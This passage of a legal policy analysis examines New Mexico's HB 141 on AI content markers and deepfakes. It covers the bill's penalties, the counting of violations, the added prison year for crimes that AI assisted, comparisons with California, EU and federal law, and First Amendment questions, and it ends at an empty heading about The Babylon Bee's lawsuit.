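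A demand had to state the subject of the investigation, describe the documents with reasonable certainty, and allow at least ten days to produce them. It could not require privileged material, or anything that would be unreasonable in an ordinary court subpoena. Before the deadline, the company could have asked the district court in Santa Fe County to cancel the demand, narrow it or allow more time. If the company ignored the demand, the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce it, and a judge could have punished further refusal as contempt.

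Clack warned that these demands "may raise privacy and constitutional concerns" but did not specify them. Court review and the subpoena limits would have addressed the most obvious worry, that the office could search a company's records unchecked. The short deadline is a more practical problem, because a company in another state might have had only ten days to hire a New Mexico lawyer and file an objection.

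The attorney general would have had to keep the demand confidential unless a court ordered otherwise. The documents and answers were mostly for the office's own staff, but the staff could have shared what they learned with state and federal law enforcement agencies. Such sharing fits awkwardly with a clause that makes the whole section "not applicable to criminal prosecutions". A defendant could have argued that the office used a civil demand to get evidence it should have sought with a warrant.

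The demands might also have helped identify people who post deepfakes anonymously. If posting the fake picture of the coach violated the act, the attorney general could have demanded the social network's records on the account that posted it. But the confidentiality rules would have stopped the office from simply giving the coach the name, and the coach might have learned it only through a court case.

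The attorney general could also have made rules to implement the act, for example on which technical standards were acceptable. But the bill did not require rules or set a deadline for them, so companies could have faced penalties before they had any guidance.

### The $15,000 penalty

The bill's text fixes the penalty at $15,000 per violation, so a judge could not have chosen a smaller sum for a minor breach. The sponsors' announcement, as NM Political Report reproduced it, instead said "up to $15,000". The attorney general would have had to win a civil suit before a violator owed any penalty, although the announcement said the office could "impose" penalties.

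The state's Unfair Practices Act is more flexible. It allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each willful violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children* (2026). HB 141's penalty was three times that maximum and required no proof of willfulness. A company whose software update accidentally disabled its markers would have owed as much per violation as one that switched them off to save money. The bill also didn't give companies a warning or time to fix a problem before penalties began.

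The state could also have recovered its legal costs. The bill entitles the attorney general to "all reasonable attorney costs and fees" in an action under the act and does not explicitly require the state to win. Its section on private lawsuits, by contrast, gives fees only to a "prevailing plaintiff". Read literally, the bill would have made a company pay the state's legal costs even if the state lost, though a court would almost certainly have rejected that reading.

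The penalty applied to any "person who violates" the act, which could have included individuals. The student who posted the picture of the coach might have owed the state $15,000 on top of any damages to the coach. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since they described the attorney general's role in their announcement as enforcing the "technical provisions". The bill is unclear because it makes someone who spreads a deepfake "civilly liable" without expressly calling the spreading a violation.

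### Counting the violations

For AI companies, large platforms and device makers, each day of noncompliance counted as a separate violation. An image service that left out its markers would have owed $450,000 after 30 days and about $5.5 million after a year.

The text does not settle whether each unmarked image would also have been a violation. Suppose the service has two million monthly US users, just under the bill's threshold for coverage, and gains one more. If each of them makes one image during those 30 days, the total depends almost entirely on the method of counting:

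| What counts as a violation | Violations in 30 days | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each day | 30 | $450,000 |
| Each image made by a New Mexico user | About 12,000 | About $180 million |
| Each image made by any US user | About 2 million | About $30 billion |

The middle row assumes that New Mexicans use the service in proportion to their share of the US population, about 0.6%. A court might have limited the count this way, although the marking rule was not limited to images made in New Mexico.

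The state could have argued that each unmarked image is a separate violation, because the bill requires a marker in the content itself. The daily rule would then cover duties with nothing else to count, such as offering a free detection tool. A company would have replied that the daily rule is the bill's only method for counting violations, and that legislators would probably not have specified $15,000 a day if they meant to charge $15,000 an image.

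The company's reading is probably closer to what the sponsors intended. The attorney general's fact sheet described fines for "every day a company is out of compliance", according to The Daily Lobo, and KUNM also reported the penalty as a daily sum. But even under this reading, the text does not make clear whether a service that had neither markers nor a detection tool for 30 days would have owed $450,000 or $900,000.

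Daily counting would also have produced penalties poorly matched to company size. The bill covered camera makers of any size, and a penalty of $5.5 million a year could bankrupt a small one but be a minor expense for a technology giant.

### Lessons from the Meta cases

Two cases that Torrez's office won against Meta in 2026, both involving the Unfair Practices Act, show how much the penalty depends on how violations are counted. In the first, a 2023 lawsuit over children's safety, the state asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 monthly teenage users in New Mexico (KSFR, 2026). At $5,000 per violation, that works out to two violations per teenager.

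The jury used a narrower measure. In *State ex rel. Torrez v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the First Judicial District Court judge told jurors to count the New Mexicans under 18 who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty for each, for a total of $375 million. HB 141 included no comparable instruction for counting unmarked images or ignored takedown requests.

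The second case led to the $25 billion privacy penalty. The jury found 43,899,720 violations, which would have cost Meta $219 billion at the maximum rate, according to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. Judge Francis Mathew wrote that the state was entitled to nearly that much, according to the Rio Grande Sun's *NM Judge Orders Meta to Pay State $25B* (2026), but he chose $25 billion instead.

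The same number of violations under HB 141 would have carried about $658 billion in penalties. The Unfair Practices Act sets only a maximum, so a judge can impose less. HB 141 did not allow this, so a judge who thought the total excessive would have had to find a constitutional reason to reduce it or count fewer violations.

### An extra year in prison

HB 141's only criminal provision, Section 10, would have added a year to the sentence for an existing felony if someone used generative AI "to assist in the commission" of it. A judge could not have suspended or deferred that year, and the offender would have had to serve it first. Although the bill's full title referred to establishing "civil and criminal liability", it would not have created a crime of making or spreading deepfakes, as HB 401 would have.

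A person who posted the fake picture to embarrass the coach would therefore not have faced prison time under HB 141. If the person had demanded money to keep the picture private, the extra year could have applied to a felony conviction for extortion. A first offense of distributing someone's sensitive images would not have qualified for the extra year because it is a misdemeanor.

For example, a fraudster might pose as a bank and use a chatbot to draft a letter to its retired customers. If the fraud is a third-degree felony, the basic sentence is normally three years, and a judge may be able to suspend all of it. HB 141 would have raised the sentence to four years, at least one of which the judge could not suspend. The increase would not have applied to a fraudster who wrote an equally convincing letter without AI.

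Torrez intended the provision to cover fraud, and his argument about AI's speed and scale makes sense for someone who uses a chatbot to send 10,000 personalized letters, but less sense for someone who asks it to correct the spelling in one letter. The bill did not require AI to have made the crime larger, easier or more harmful, and "assist" could cover very minor help. Legislators could have limited the increase to cases where AI substantially contributed to the crime.

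Section 10 also did not define a generative AI system. The bill's definition applied only to Sections 1 through 9, while Section 10 would have gone into the state's general sentencing law. Courts might have borrowed the definition, but defendants could have disputed whether it covered an email program's suggested replies or a search engine's AI summary. The increase would not have applied to first-degree murder, because that is a capital felony in New Mexico.

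### Multiple charges and accomplices

New Mexico's law on guns in crimes is a guide to how courts might have applied the extra year. The current version, *Section 31-18-16* of the New Mexico Statutes (2023), adds one to five years to a sentence for various uses of a firearm. It is structured much like Section 10, and its annotations summarize decades of court decisions.

Courts have added the firearm increase to each felony committed with a gun. HB 141 would probably have worked the same way, and KUNM reported that it would add a year "for every charge". A defendant facing 12 charges, as Gallagher did, could then have received up to 12 extra years instead of one if AI had assisted with each offense and the judge ordered consecutive sentences.

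The increase might also have applied to accomplices. Courts have held that the firearm law can cover a person who helped with a crime in which somebody else used the gun, because the statute requires only that "a firearm was used". Section 10 has similar wording, so the fraudster's friend who opened a bank account for the money could have received the extra year without using the chatbot.

Some court rulings on guns favor defendants. The courts have held that possessing a gun during a felony does not by itself count as "use", so having a chatbot on the fraudster's phone would presumably not have been enough either. In 2010 the state Court of Appeals also allowed an offender to serve the mandatory year for a firearm under house arrest with electronic monitoring. A judge might have allowed the same for the year added for AI.

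Section 10 is harder to apply when using AI is already part of the crime. A second conviction for distributing AI-made election deepfakes is a felony in New Mexico, so Section 10 could have added a year for the use of AI, which prosecutors already had to prove. In a 1993 manslaughter case, the state Court of Appeals refused to add a year for using a firearm because negligent use of a gun was already part of the offense. In 2017, however, the state Supreme Court allowed the increase for assault with a deadly weapon because it found that the legislature had authorized both punishments. Prosecutors could have made a similar argument about Section 10 because it referred to any "noncapital felony."

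### Could a judge decide that AI was used?

Section 10 allowed either "the district court or a jury" to find that AI had assisted the crime. The US Constitution limits when a judge can make that finding. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), a defendant pleaded guilty to a gun offense with a maximum sentence of ten years. The judge then found that the defendant had acted out of bias and imposed 12 years. The US Supreme Court overturned the sentence. It held that a jury must find, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact other than a previous conviction that raises a sentence above the legal maximum.

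New Mexico's Supreme Court applied that rule in *State v. Frawley* (Chávez, 2007). A jury had convicted Douglas Frawley of two third-degree felonies, each with a basic sentence of three years. The judge added a year to each after finding aggravating circumstances such as a lack of remorse. The state argued, in effect, that three years was the middle of a permitted range. The court held that three years was the maximum, because the judge could not go higher without finding facts the jury had not found.

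The fraudster's case would be almost identical. If a jury convicted the fraudster without deciding whether a chatbot had helped, the Constitution would bar the judge from making that finding and adding a year to the sentence. The judge could add the year if the fraudster had waived the right to a jury on that question or had admitted the chatbot's help in a guilty plea.

This would probably not have made all of Section 10 invalid. The court struck down the law in Frawley's case because it required a finding "by the judge" and left no role for a jury. Section 10 mentions a jury, so courts could have applied it lawfully by sending the question to one. The New Mexico Court of Appeals (2013) read a similar phrase in the firearm law, "the court or jury", this way, agreeing that a jury must find that the defendant committed the particular felony with a firearm.

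But the firearm law gives clearer directions. If there is enough evidence that someone used a gun in one of the listed crimes, the judge must put a separate written question to the jury. Section 10 required a "separate finding of fact" but did not tell the judge to ask the jury for one. A judge who relied on the words "district court" could easily have made a mistake that an appeals court would need to correct.

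Trial courts make such mistakes even with clearer directions. In *State v. Coble-Ramirez* (Hanisee, 2025), the Court of Appeals canceled the firearm sentence increases on four convictions. The trial court had asked jurors whether the defendant "used" a firearm, but the law at the time required them to find that someone had "brandished" one. In an AI case, a fraud verdict would not have been enough for a sentence increase, even if everyone at the trial had assumed that a chatbot wrote the fraudulent letters.

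The bill also did not require prosecutors to warn defendants that they would seek the extra year. In *State v. Badoni* (Castillo, 2002), the Court of Appeals held that the formal charges do not have to mention a longer sentence for using a firearm if the defendant has enough notice to prepare a response. Kevin Badoni plainly had that notice, since he claimed he had fired in self-defense. But someone charged with sending fraudulent letters might not expect to argue about what software wrote them.

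HB 141 could have fixed these problems by using the state's existing procedure for aggravating circumstances for the AI finding. New Mexico legislators rewrote the law on aggravating circumstances after Frawley's case, in *HB 208*, which took effect in July 2009. Under that law, the trial jury decides whether there were aggravating circumstances, the state must prove them beyond a reasonable doubt, and it must give at least five days' notice. A defendant who gives up a jury trial on the crime itself can still have a jury decide on the aggravating circumstances.

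### The effect on the courts

Hayne expected the state courts to spend money on new procedures and on training staff to record violations, but gave no dollar estimate. The cost would have depended on how often the state enforced the law and how many prosecutions followed. Hayne also said the extra cases could affect two of the courts' performance measures, the share of cases they complete and the change in the number of new filings.

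Hayne's analysis omits the jury question, which could have created work even without new prosecutions. Generative AI is now common enough that prosecutors could have sought the extra year in many ordinary felony cases. Each contested request would have required evidence about the defendant's use of AI and another question for the jury, and could have led to an appeal over how the judge worded that question.

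## How does it compare with laws elsewhere?

HB 141's technical rules closely follow California's AI Transparency Act. A company that already complied with that act would have needed few engineering changes for New Mexico but would have faced much larger legal risks. The California act has no counterpart to HB 141's right to sue, its damages of $1,000 per view or its extra year in prison. A federal law now gives victims of sexual deepfakes a stronger takedown right than HB 141 would have.

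### California's AI Transparency Act

California wrote its act through three bills. In 2024, SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker, set out the duties of AI companies. In October 2025, AB 853 extended the act to platforms, device makers and websites that host AI models. SB 1000 then rewrote the AI companies' duties on 30 September 2026.

HB 141 resembles the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) as amended by AB 853, and much of the wording is the same. Both define "latent" as "present but not manifest" and list the same four items for the hidden marker. SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces in full, kept those four items but changed many of the rules around them.

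| | HB 141 | California before SB 1000 | California now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies covered | Consumer services with more than two million monthly US users | Developers of systems with more than one million monthly users | Developers of any publicly accessible system |
| Hidden marker | Required | Required | Required where technically feasible |
| Visible label | Company must offer it | Company must offer it | No duty |
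| Free detection tool | Required | Required | Required, but can be another company's |
| License rule | Revoke within 96 hours | Revoke within 96 hours | End access or send a notice within 72 hours |
| Platform duties start | 20 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Camera duties start | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Penalty per violation | $15,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
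| Who can sue | Attorney general and private plaintiffs | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel |

As of December 2026, only the AI companies' duties are in force in California. They were due to start in January, but AB 853 postponed them to 2 August. (*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, gives the date as 1 August.) HB 141 would have applied to AI companies about ten weeks before California's act did, and to platforms more than seven months before. New Mexico would therefore have had to work out how to enforce the platform rules without California's experience.

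The two texts also place the main duty on different companies. Suppose a photo app with three million American users runs on an image model that another company developed. HB 141 would have made the app's operator responsible for marking the pictures. California makes the model's developer responsible, and the developer passes the obligation on to the app's operator through its license.

California's act also covers websites that offer AI models for download. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a system that does not add the required marker. HB 141 had no such rule. California's rule will close only part of the gap left by models that people run on their own computers, since users can still download a model that does not add the marker from a site that ignores the law.

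HB 141 borrowed its definition of generative AI, which mentions text, from California's law. California's duties apply only to images, video and audio, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains. HB 141's duties don't include the same limit, so it is unclear whether they cover text.

### What California changed in September 2026

SB 1000 removed the user threshold, so the act now applies to small developers as well as to Google. This matters for "undressing" apps, many of which may never reach two million American users. An app like Polyverse, which was named in reports on the Gallagher case, would now have to mark its images if it were available in California and its operator had developed the underlying system.

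The rewrite also dealt with a mismatch between the duties of AI companies and platforms. Becker told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that platforms had to read only markers that followed widely adopted standards, while AI companies did not have to use markers that worked with those standards. A company could have marked every picture in a way that no platform had to recognize. SB 1000 now requires AI companies' markers to comply with widely recognized standards or work alongside them.

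HB 141 would have avoided this mismatch by requiring more of platforms. They would have had to detect system provenance data, with no exception for unusual formats. A social network can't read a rival's secret watermark without the rival's help, so it might have broken the rule through no fault of its own.

Some people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy speak through AI voice tools. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, told the committee that marking this speech as AI-generated misrepresents words that a person chose and may reveal that the speaker has a disability. California responded with an exemption, lasting until 2029, for systems designed mainly as assistive technology. A developer that falsely claims the exemption faces a $50,000 penalty. HB 141 had no such exemption, so a voice service with enough users would have had to mark everything these customers said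 through it.

SB 1000 had little organized opposition. The committee listed no opponents in June, and the state Senate had passed an earlier version by 33 votes to 1. TechNet, a technology industry group, offered its support if legislators made further changes, including an exemption for systems sold to businesses. It preferred hidden markers to visible labels, which it called unfeasible. That suggests large technology companies can accept a marking law, at least one that doesn't allow private lawsuits.

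New Mexico's drafters introduced HB 141 eight months before California made its changes, so they could not draw on them. If the bill had passed, by October New Mexico would have had rules much like those California had already replaced. The attorney general could have clarified some of New Mexico's rules through rulemaking, but only the legislature could have removed a duty such as offering the visible label.

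### What New Mexico would have added

The California act regulates companies, and HB 141 would have regulated individuals too. If a student used a large AI service to make the fake picture of the coach drinking on the team bus, California's act would require the service to mark the picture but would not make the student liable for posting it. Under HB 141, the coach could have sued the student, and someone who used AI to commit a felony could have spent an extra year in prison.

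California deals with some harmful deepfakes in separate laws. One of them, AB 2355, requires clear disclosures in campaign materials altered with AI, according to the Assembly committee. Victims in California may therefore have a legal remedy even though the AI Transparency Act gives them no right to sue. HB 141 covered both the technical marking of content and liability for spreading it, which California mostly handles in separate laws.

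HB 141 would also have required platforms to add their name and the posting date to a file's provenance data and to provide a form for takedown requests under the act, neither of which California requires.

The New Mexico bill and the California law both count each day of noncompliance as a violation, so the same lapse would have cost a company three times as much in New Mexico. However, California lets more public officials sue, so a city attorney could bring a case even if the state attorney general did not. In New Mexico, only the attorney general and private plaintiffs could have sued.

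### Washington and Minnesota

Washington state enacted a narrower marking law two months after Serrato introduced HB 141. The governor approved it on 24 March 2026, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 February 2027. Summit Law Group's *What Lawyers and AI Companies Need to Know About Washington's HB 1170* explains that the law covers generative AI systems with more than one million monthly users that consumers in Washington can use for personal purposes. It exempts state, local and tribal governments. Clack had asked for a similar exemption from HB 401 in New Mexico.

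The Washington law requires companies to identify images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable". A visible watermark or data inside the file could meet this requirement, according to Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026). The word "commercially" lets a company argue that a stronger marker would cost too much, which neither HB 141 nor California's law allows.

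Washington senators removed a requirement that companies offer a detection tool, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report*, although Axios reports that companies must offer detection tools. Senators also removed a separate requirement for latent disclosures, but kept a duty to take reasonable steps to make provenance data hard to remove.

Only Washington's attorney general can enforce these rules, and the penalty is limited to $100,000 per company. At HB 141's rate, a company would have owed more than that after seven days. The limit makes the cost of a mistake predictable, but $100,000 is a small sum to a company with a million monthly users, and some companies might pay it rather than redesign a product.

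Unlike HB 141, which would not have banned any app, a new Minnesota law aims to prohibit "nudification" technology, the kind used in undressing apps. xAI, the company behind Grok, has sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, thinks these apps deserve public shaming but considers the law far too broad.

### The European Union's marking rule

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act also requires AI companies to put hidden, machine-readable markers in what their systems produce, so that software can recognize it as artificially generated or manipulated. The rule covers text as well as images, audio and video, and applies regardless of the number of users.

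The start date of the EU's marking rule depends on when a system went on the market. EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the package took effect on 27 July. Systems put on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately. Older systems had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so the rule now applies to both.

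Another part of Article 50 requires businesses and other professional users of AI to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. HB 141 never included this requirement. Under the bill, an advertising agency could have published a realistic fake of a celebrity without a visible label, although the celebrity could have sued if the fake met the bill's test for harm.

The European and Californian marking rules are similar enough for a company to use much of the same technology for both. The main difference is how they treat text. Three academics who chaired the working group on marking for the EU's voluntary code of practice said that California's act had been instrumental in shaping their rules, and that the two were aligned. Their statement appears in a press release from Becker's office, which had an interest in promoting the act.

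The July amendments also strengthened a ban on AI systems used to generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, according to Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026). The ban is closer to Minnesota's approach than to New Mexico's.

### The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is an important exception to Torrez's complaint that Congress had passed no meaningful law on AI. It criminalizes publishing intimate images, including those made with AI, without the consent of the person shown.

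The act also requires platforms to take these images down, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this part of the law. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies they know of (FTC, 2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes the rule as broadly covering websites, apps and online services that host users' material. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, about three and a half times HB 141's penalty.

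For a student depicted in a fake nude, the federal rule is stronger than HB 141's takedown provision. The federal rule requires platforms to remove the image, while HB 141 required only a response within 72 hours. It also applies to small forums, whereas HB 141's provision applied only to platforms with more than two million users. But the federal rule does not cover the picture of the coach drinking on a bus, because it is not intimate. HB 141 would have covered both cases, as well as fake recordings of a candidate taking a bribe.

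Congress could more easily set a firm deadline because it limited the law to intimate images. A moderator can usually see whether a picture is sexual, although it can be harder to tell whether the person consented. To act on the coach's request, a moderator would also have to know whether the depicted event happened, which neither of those judgments requires.

The FTC began enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act with a public complaint site and warning letters. Newsroom America reported on 20 May that the agency had written to a dozen websites, urging them to comply. The FTC intended to enforce the law "vigorously", according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026). The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) told platforms to be ready to prove they comply and to make removal requests easy to track, for instance by numbering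 them.

In September the FTC was still asking for complaints. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells people to report a platform that has not removed an image or responded after 48 hours. The FTC can use complaints to decide which sites to investigate, but they are a poor measure of how often platforms obey the law, because many victims will not know about the complaint site or will not want to describe the image to a government agency.

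The Justice Department has also acted against websites that specialize in this material. In June 2026 it seized sites that had published fake nude and sexual images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizure can work against operators who would never have cooperated with HB 141's takedown form.

### What would change for a company that already follows California's rules?

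New Mexicans already benefit from California's act. As written, it requires AI services available in California to mark the pictures they generate even when the user is elsewhere, such as in Albuquerque. A New Mexico law would therefore add fewer marked pictures than its text suggests, but it would let New Mexico enforce the duty itself.

If New Mexico passed HB 141 unchanged in 2027, when California's platform rules will also be in force, a large image service could keep the marker it uses for California, since the required contents are nearly the same. But a marker that is lawful in California could still violate New Mexico's law, because HB 141's durability requirement had no exception for technical feasibility.

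The service would also have to offer a visible label again if it had dropped the option after SB 1000. Its detection tool might need changes too. California lets a tool show personal information, such as a photographer's name, if that person has expressly agreed. HB 141 would have barred the tool from showing personal provenance data even with consent, though its exception for digital signatures might have allowed a signed name.

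Licensing would require a bigger change. If a customer accidentally disabled the marker, California's process could allow up to seven days after the discovery to repair it, with 72 hours for the service to send a notice and 96 for the customer to respond. HB 141 would have required the service to revoke the license within four days, so a service that followed California's process could break New Mexico's law.

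A social network would have more to build. It would already detect provenance data and show it to users, but it would have to add its name and the posting date to each file's data. It could adapt the form it uses for TAKE IT DOWN requests to accept complaints about other deepfakes. Training staff to answer those complaints would be harder.

The camera rules in New Mexico's bill are nearly identical to California's, so a phone maker would have to change almost nothing. A phone designed for California would probably comply in New Mexico if its owner could switch the marker off.

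For all three companies, the larger cost would come from mistakes. If the image service's markers failed for 30 days, it could owe New Mexico $450,000 on top of California's $150,000. If the social network's software accidentally removed a marker from a viral deepfake, the network would owe nothing in California but might face a claim for $1,000 per view in New Mexico.

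## Would the bill conflict with free speech or with the federal shield for platforms?

Parts of HB 141 probably would have conflicted with free speech or with the federal shield for platforms, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Courts would have been most likely to uphold the hidden markers and the camera rule, and least likely to uphold huge damages against people who shared a fake they believed was real. Section 230 would have blocked many lawsuits over deepfakes, including some against ordinary users.

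No court ever considered HB 141. But judges have ruled on deepfake laws in other states, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee has challenged New Mexico's 2024 election law, HB 182, in federal court.

### Three levels of review

The First Amendment limits the government's power both to restrict speech and to force people to speak. Judges apply different tests depending on what a law does:

| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
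|---|---|---|
| Lenient review | Factual disclosures about a company's goods or services | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |
| Exacting scrutiny | Disclaimers on campaign advertising | The rule is substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored to it |
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that restrict or compel speech because of its content | The rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means |

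The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. In 2025 the Supreme Court said it had upheld only one speech law under strict scrutiny, as The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026) points out.

### Making companies disclose facts

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without adding that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such ads to mention those costs. Under this test, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells.

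HB 141's hidden marker fits the test fairly well. Everything in it, from the company's name to the time of creation, would have been a fact about the company's own product. A close parallel is a federal rule that meat labels must name the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that rule in 2014 and concluded that the lenient test can apply even when the label's purpose is not to prevent deception.

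An AI company could have replied that a picture is not an advertisement. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of their past collections had gone to charity. The court applied stricter review because the commercial part of a fundraising appeal was inseparable from the protected speech. A user's AI cartoon of the governor is also protected speech, and the marker would have been inside it. But the North Carolina law changed what donors heard, while a hidden marker leaves the cartoon looking the same, so the state would probably have had the better argument.

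The durability requirement would have been harder to defend. Current technology cannot reliably meet it, so a judge could easily find it unduly burdensome.

The visible label and the camera marker raise fewer problems because people could have declined both. A satirist who used a large AI service would not have had to caption a joke, whereas HB 182 requires a disclaimer even on satire.

The platforms' duty to display provenance data is a closer case. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media companies publish their policies on content moderation and hate speech. According to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2024), the court found that parts of the law probably compelled noncommercial speech and could not survive the strictest review. In November 2025, Morrison Foerster (2025) reported, a federal judge in Colorado paused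 a law requiring pop-up health warnings on social media after finding that the warnings were compelled speech. Colorado and New Mexico are in the same federal circuit, but one trial judge's ruling does not bind another.

HB 141 would have required less of platforms than either law. They would have had to show whatever data was in a file, without taking a position on hate speech or repeating a warning written by the state. The platforms' best reply is that some of this data would have been false, because the bill allowed unsigned metadata that a forger could edit. Showing false data is hard to call a purely factual disclosure.

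### Punishing realistic fakes

A false statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Mexico, applied that decision in 2021 to a Kansas law aimed at activists who hid their identity to film inside animal facilities. The court held that false speech gets less protection only when the speech itself imminently causes a harm that the law recognizes.

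Damage to reputation is such a harm, and states have long let people sue for defamation. But the Constitution limits those suits, especially when the plaintiff is a public figure. The main case is *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama city commissioner had won $500,000 over minor errors in a civil rights advertisement. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The test does not require spite. The court later extended it to other public figures and explained that a speaker is reckless if they seriously doubt that the statement is true.

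HB 141 also used the word "recklessly", but to mean that the person sharing a deepfake disregarded the likely harm, not the likely falsity. Suppose a voter posts the fake recording of a mayoral candidate taking a bribe and believes it is real. The candidate would lose a defamation suit because the voter had no serious doubts about the recording. Under HB 141, the candidate could win because the voter knew the recording would damage the candidate's reputation.

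That result would almost certainly be unconstitutional. New Mexico's courts try to interpret statutes in ways that avoid constitutional problems, so a state court might have read an actual malice requirement into the bill for public figures. There is little support for that reading in the text. Someone who knows that a recording is likely to "defame" a candidate arguably knows it is false, but the bill also covered any other "reputational harm".

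Private individuals have less to prove in defamation cases. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a state can let them recover their actual losses if the speaker was careless about the truth. But when the subject is of public concern, they must prove actual malice to win damages without evidence of a loss. HB 141 allowed recovery of $1,000 per view without evidence of a loss or proof that the speaker was even careless about the truth.

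It is unclear which rules would apply to the coach in the fake picture. Oklahoma's Supreme Court treated a grade-school wrestling coach as a public official in 1978, but Utah's declined to treat a high school basketball coach as one in 2007. Even as a private person, the coach might have had to prove actual malice to claim the per-view sum, because drinking on a team bus is arguably a matter of public concern.

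The state could still have made a respectable case for this part of the bill. HB 141 covered only believable fakes likely to harm an identifiable person, and much of what it covered was already defamation. The supreme courts of Vermont, in 2019, and Minnesota, in 2020, also upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, both under strict scrutiny. A believable fake nude of a private person does similar damage and contributes nothing to public debate.

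Opponents would have answered that if defamation law already covers the worst cases, the bill would mainly affect speech that defamation law protects. They could also have pointed out that HB 141 covered only AI fakes and not equally convincing fakes made by other means. Torrez partly answered this in his 2025 opinion on HB 182, arguing that a legislature does not have to solve a whole problem at once. But under strict scrutiny, such gaps can lead judges to doubt that a law really serves its stated purpose.

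### Rulings on other states' election laws

California's dispute over election deepfakes began with an AI parody of Kamala Harris that Christopher Kohls made and Elon Musk reposted on X. Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice this way should be illegal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. In September 2024 Newsom signed AB 2839, which let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue over it, and AB 2655, which regulated platforms. Kohls sued the same month.

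Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that the law was too vague, did not use the least restrictive means, and discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. For example, it punished deepfakes that could hurt a candidate but not those that could help one.

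California had argued that AB 2839 was like defamation law. Mendez disagreed, partly because the law covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, which he considered speculative. HB 141 used the same phrase. It also let people sue who were not shown in the deepfake, which is close to California's mistake of letting every recipient sue. New Mexico could have replied that its bill did not single out political speech or cover vague injuries such as harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects".

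Hawaii's law required a state of mind closer to the one in HB 141. It punished people for "recklessly distributing" deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or changing how people voted, Fox News reported. Penalties included jail and fines. The law exempted media with a suitable disclaimer, according to FindLaw's copy of the decision. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park applied strict scrutiny and ruled for The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident who shares its posts, according to The Washington Times (2026). She found that targeted replies to false content appeared to be a workable alternative that restricted less speech.

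A September 2026 ruling in Montana is more worrying for HB 182. Weeks before the election, a federal judge restricted enforcement of a Montana law that required disclosures on campaign deepfakes (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). The judge, Susan Watters, sided with a political action committee accused of violating the law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The case suggests that a state cannot count on courts to uphold a disclosure rule just because it lets people publish.

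Minnesota has so far had more success defending its law, which makes it a crime to spread an election deepfake without the depicted person's consent in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the law, but did not decide whether it was constitutional. The judge found that Kohls, who labels his videos as parody, did not face a real threat of prosecution, and that a state legislator who also sued had waited too long.

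X challenged the Minnesota law in April 2025, in a suit separate from xAI's over nudification apps. It argued that platforms facing criminal penalties would remove lawful political speech to be safe, and that the law violated both the First Amendment and Section 230. It is unclear whether a court has ruled on those claims. HB 141 would have been more open to challenge than Minnesota's law in one respect, because Minnesota's law applies only if the person knew the content was a deepfake or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

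### The Babylon Bee's suit against New Mexico

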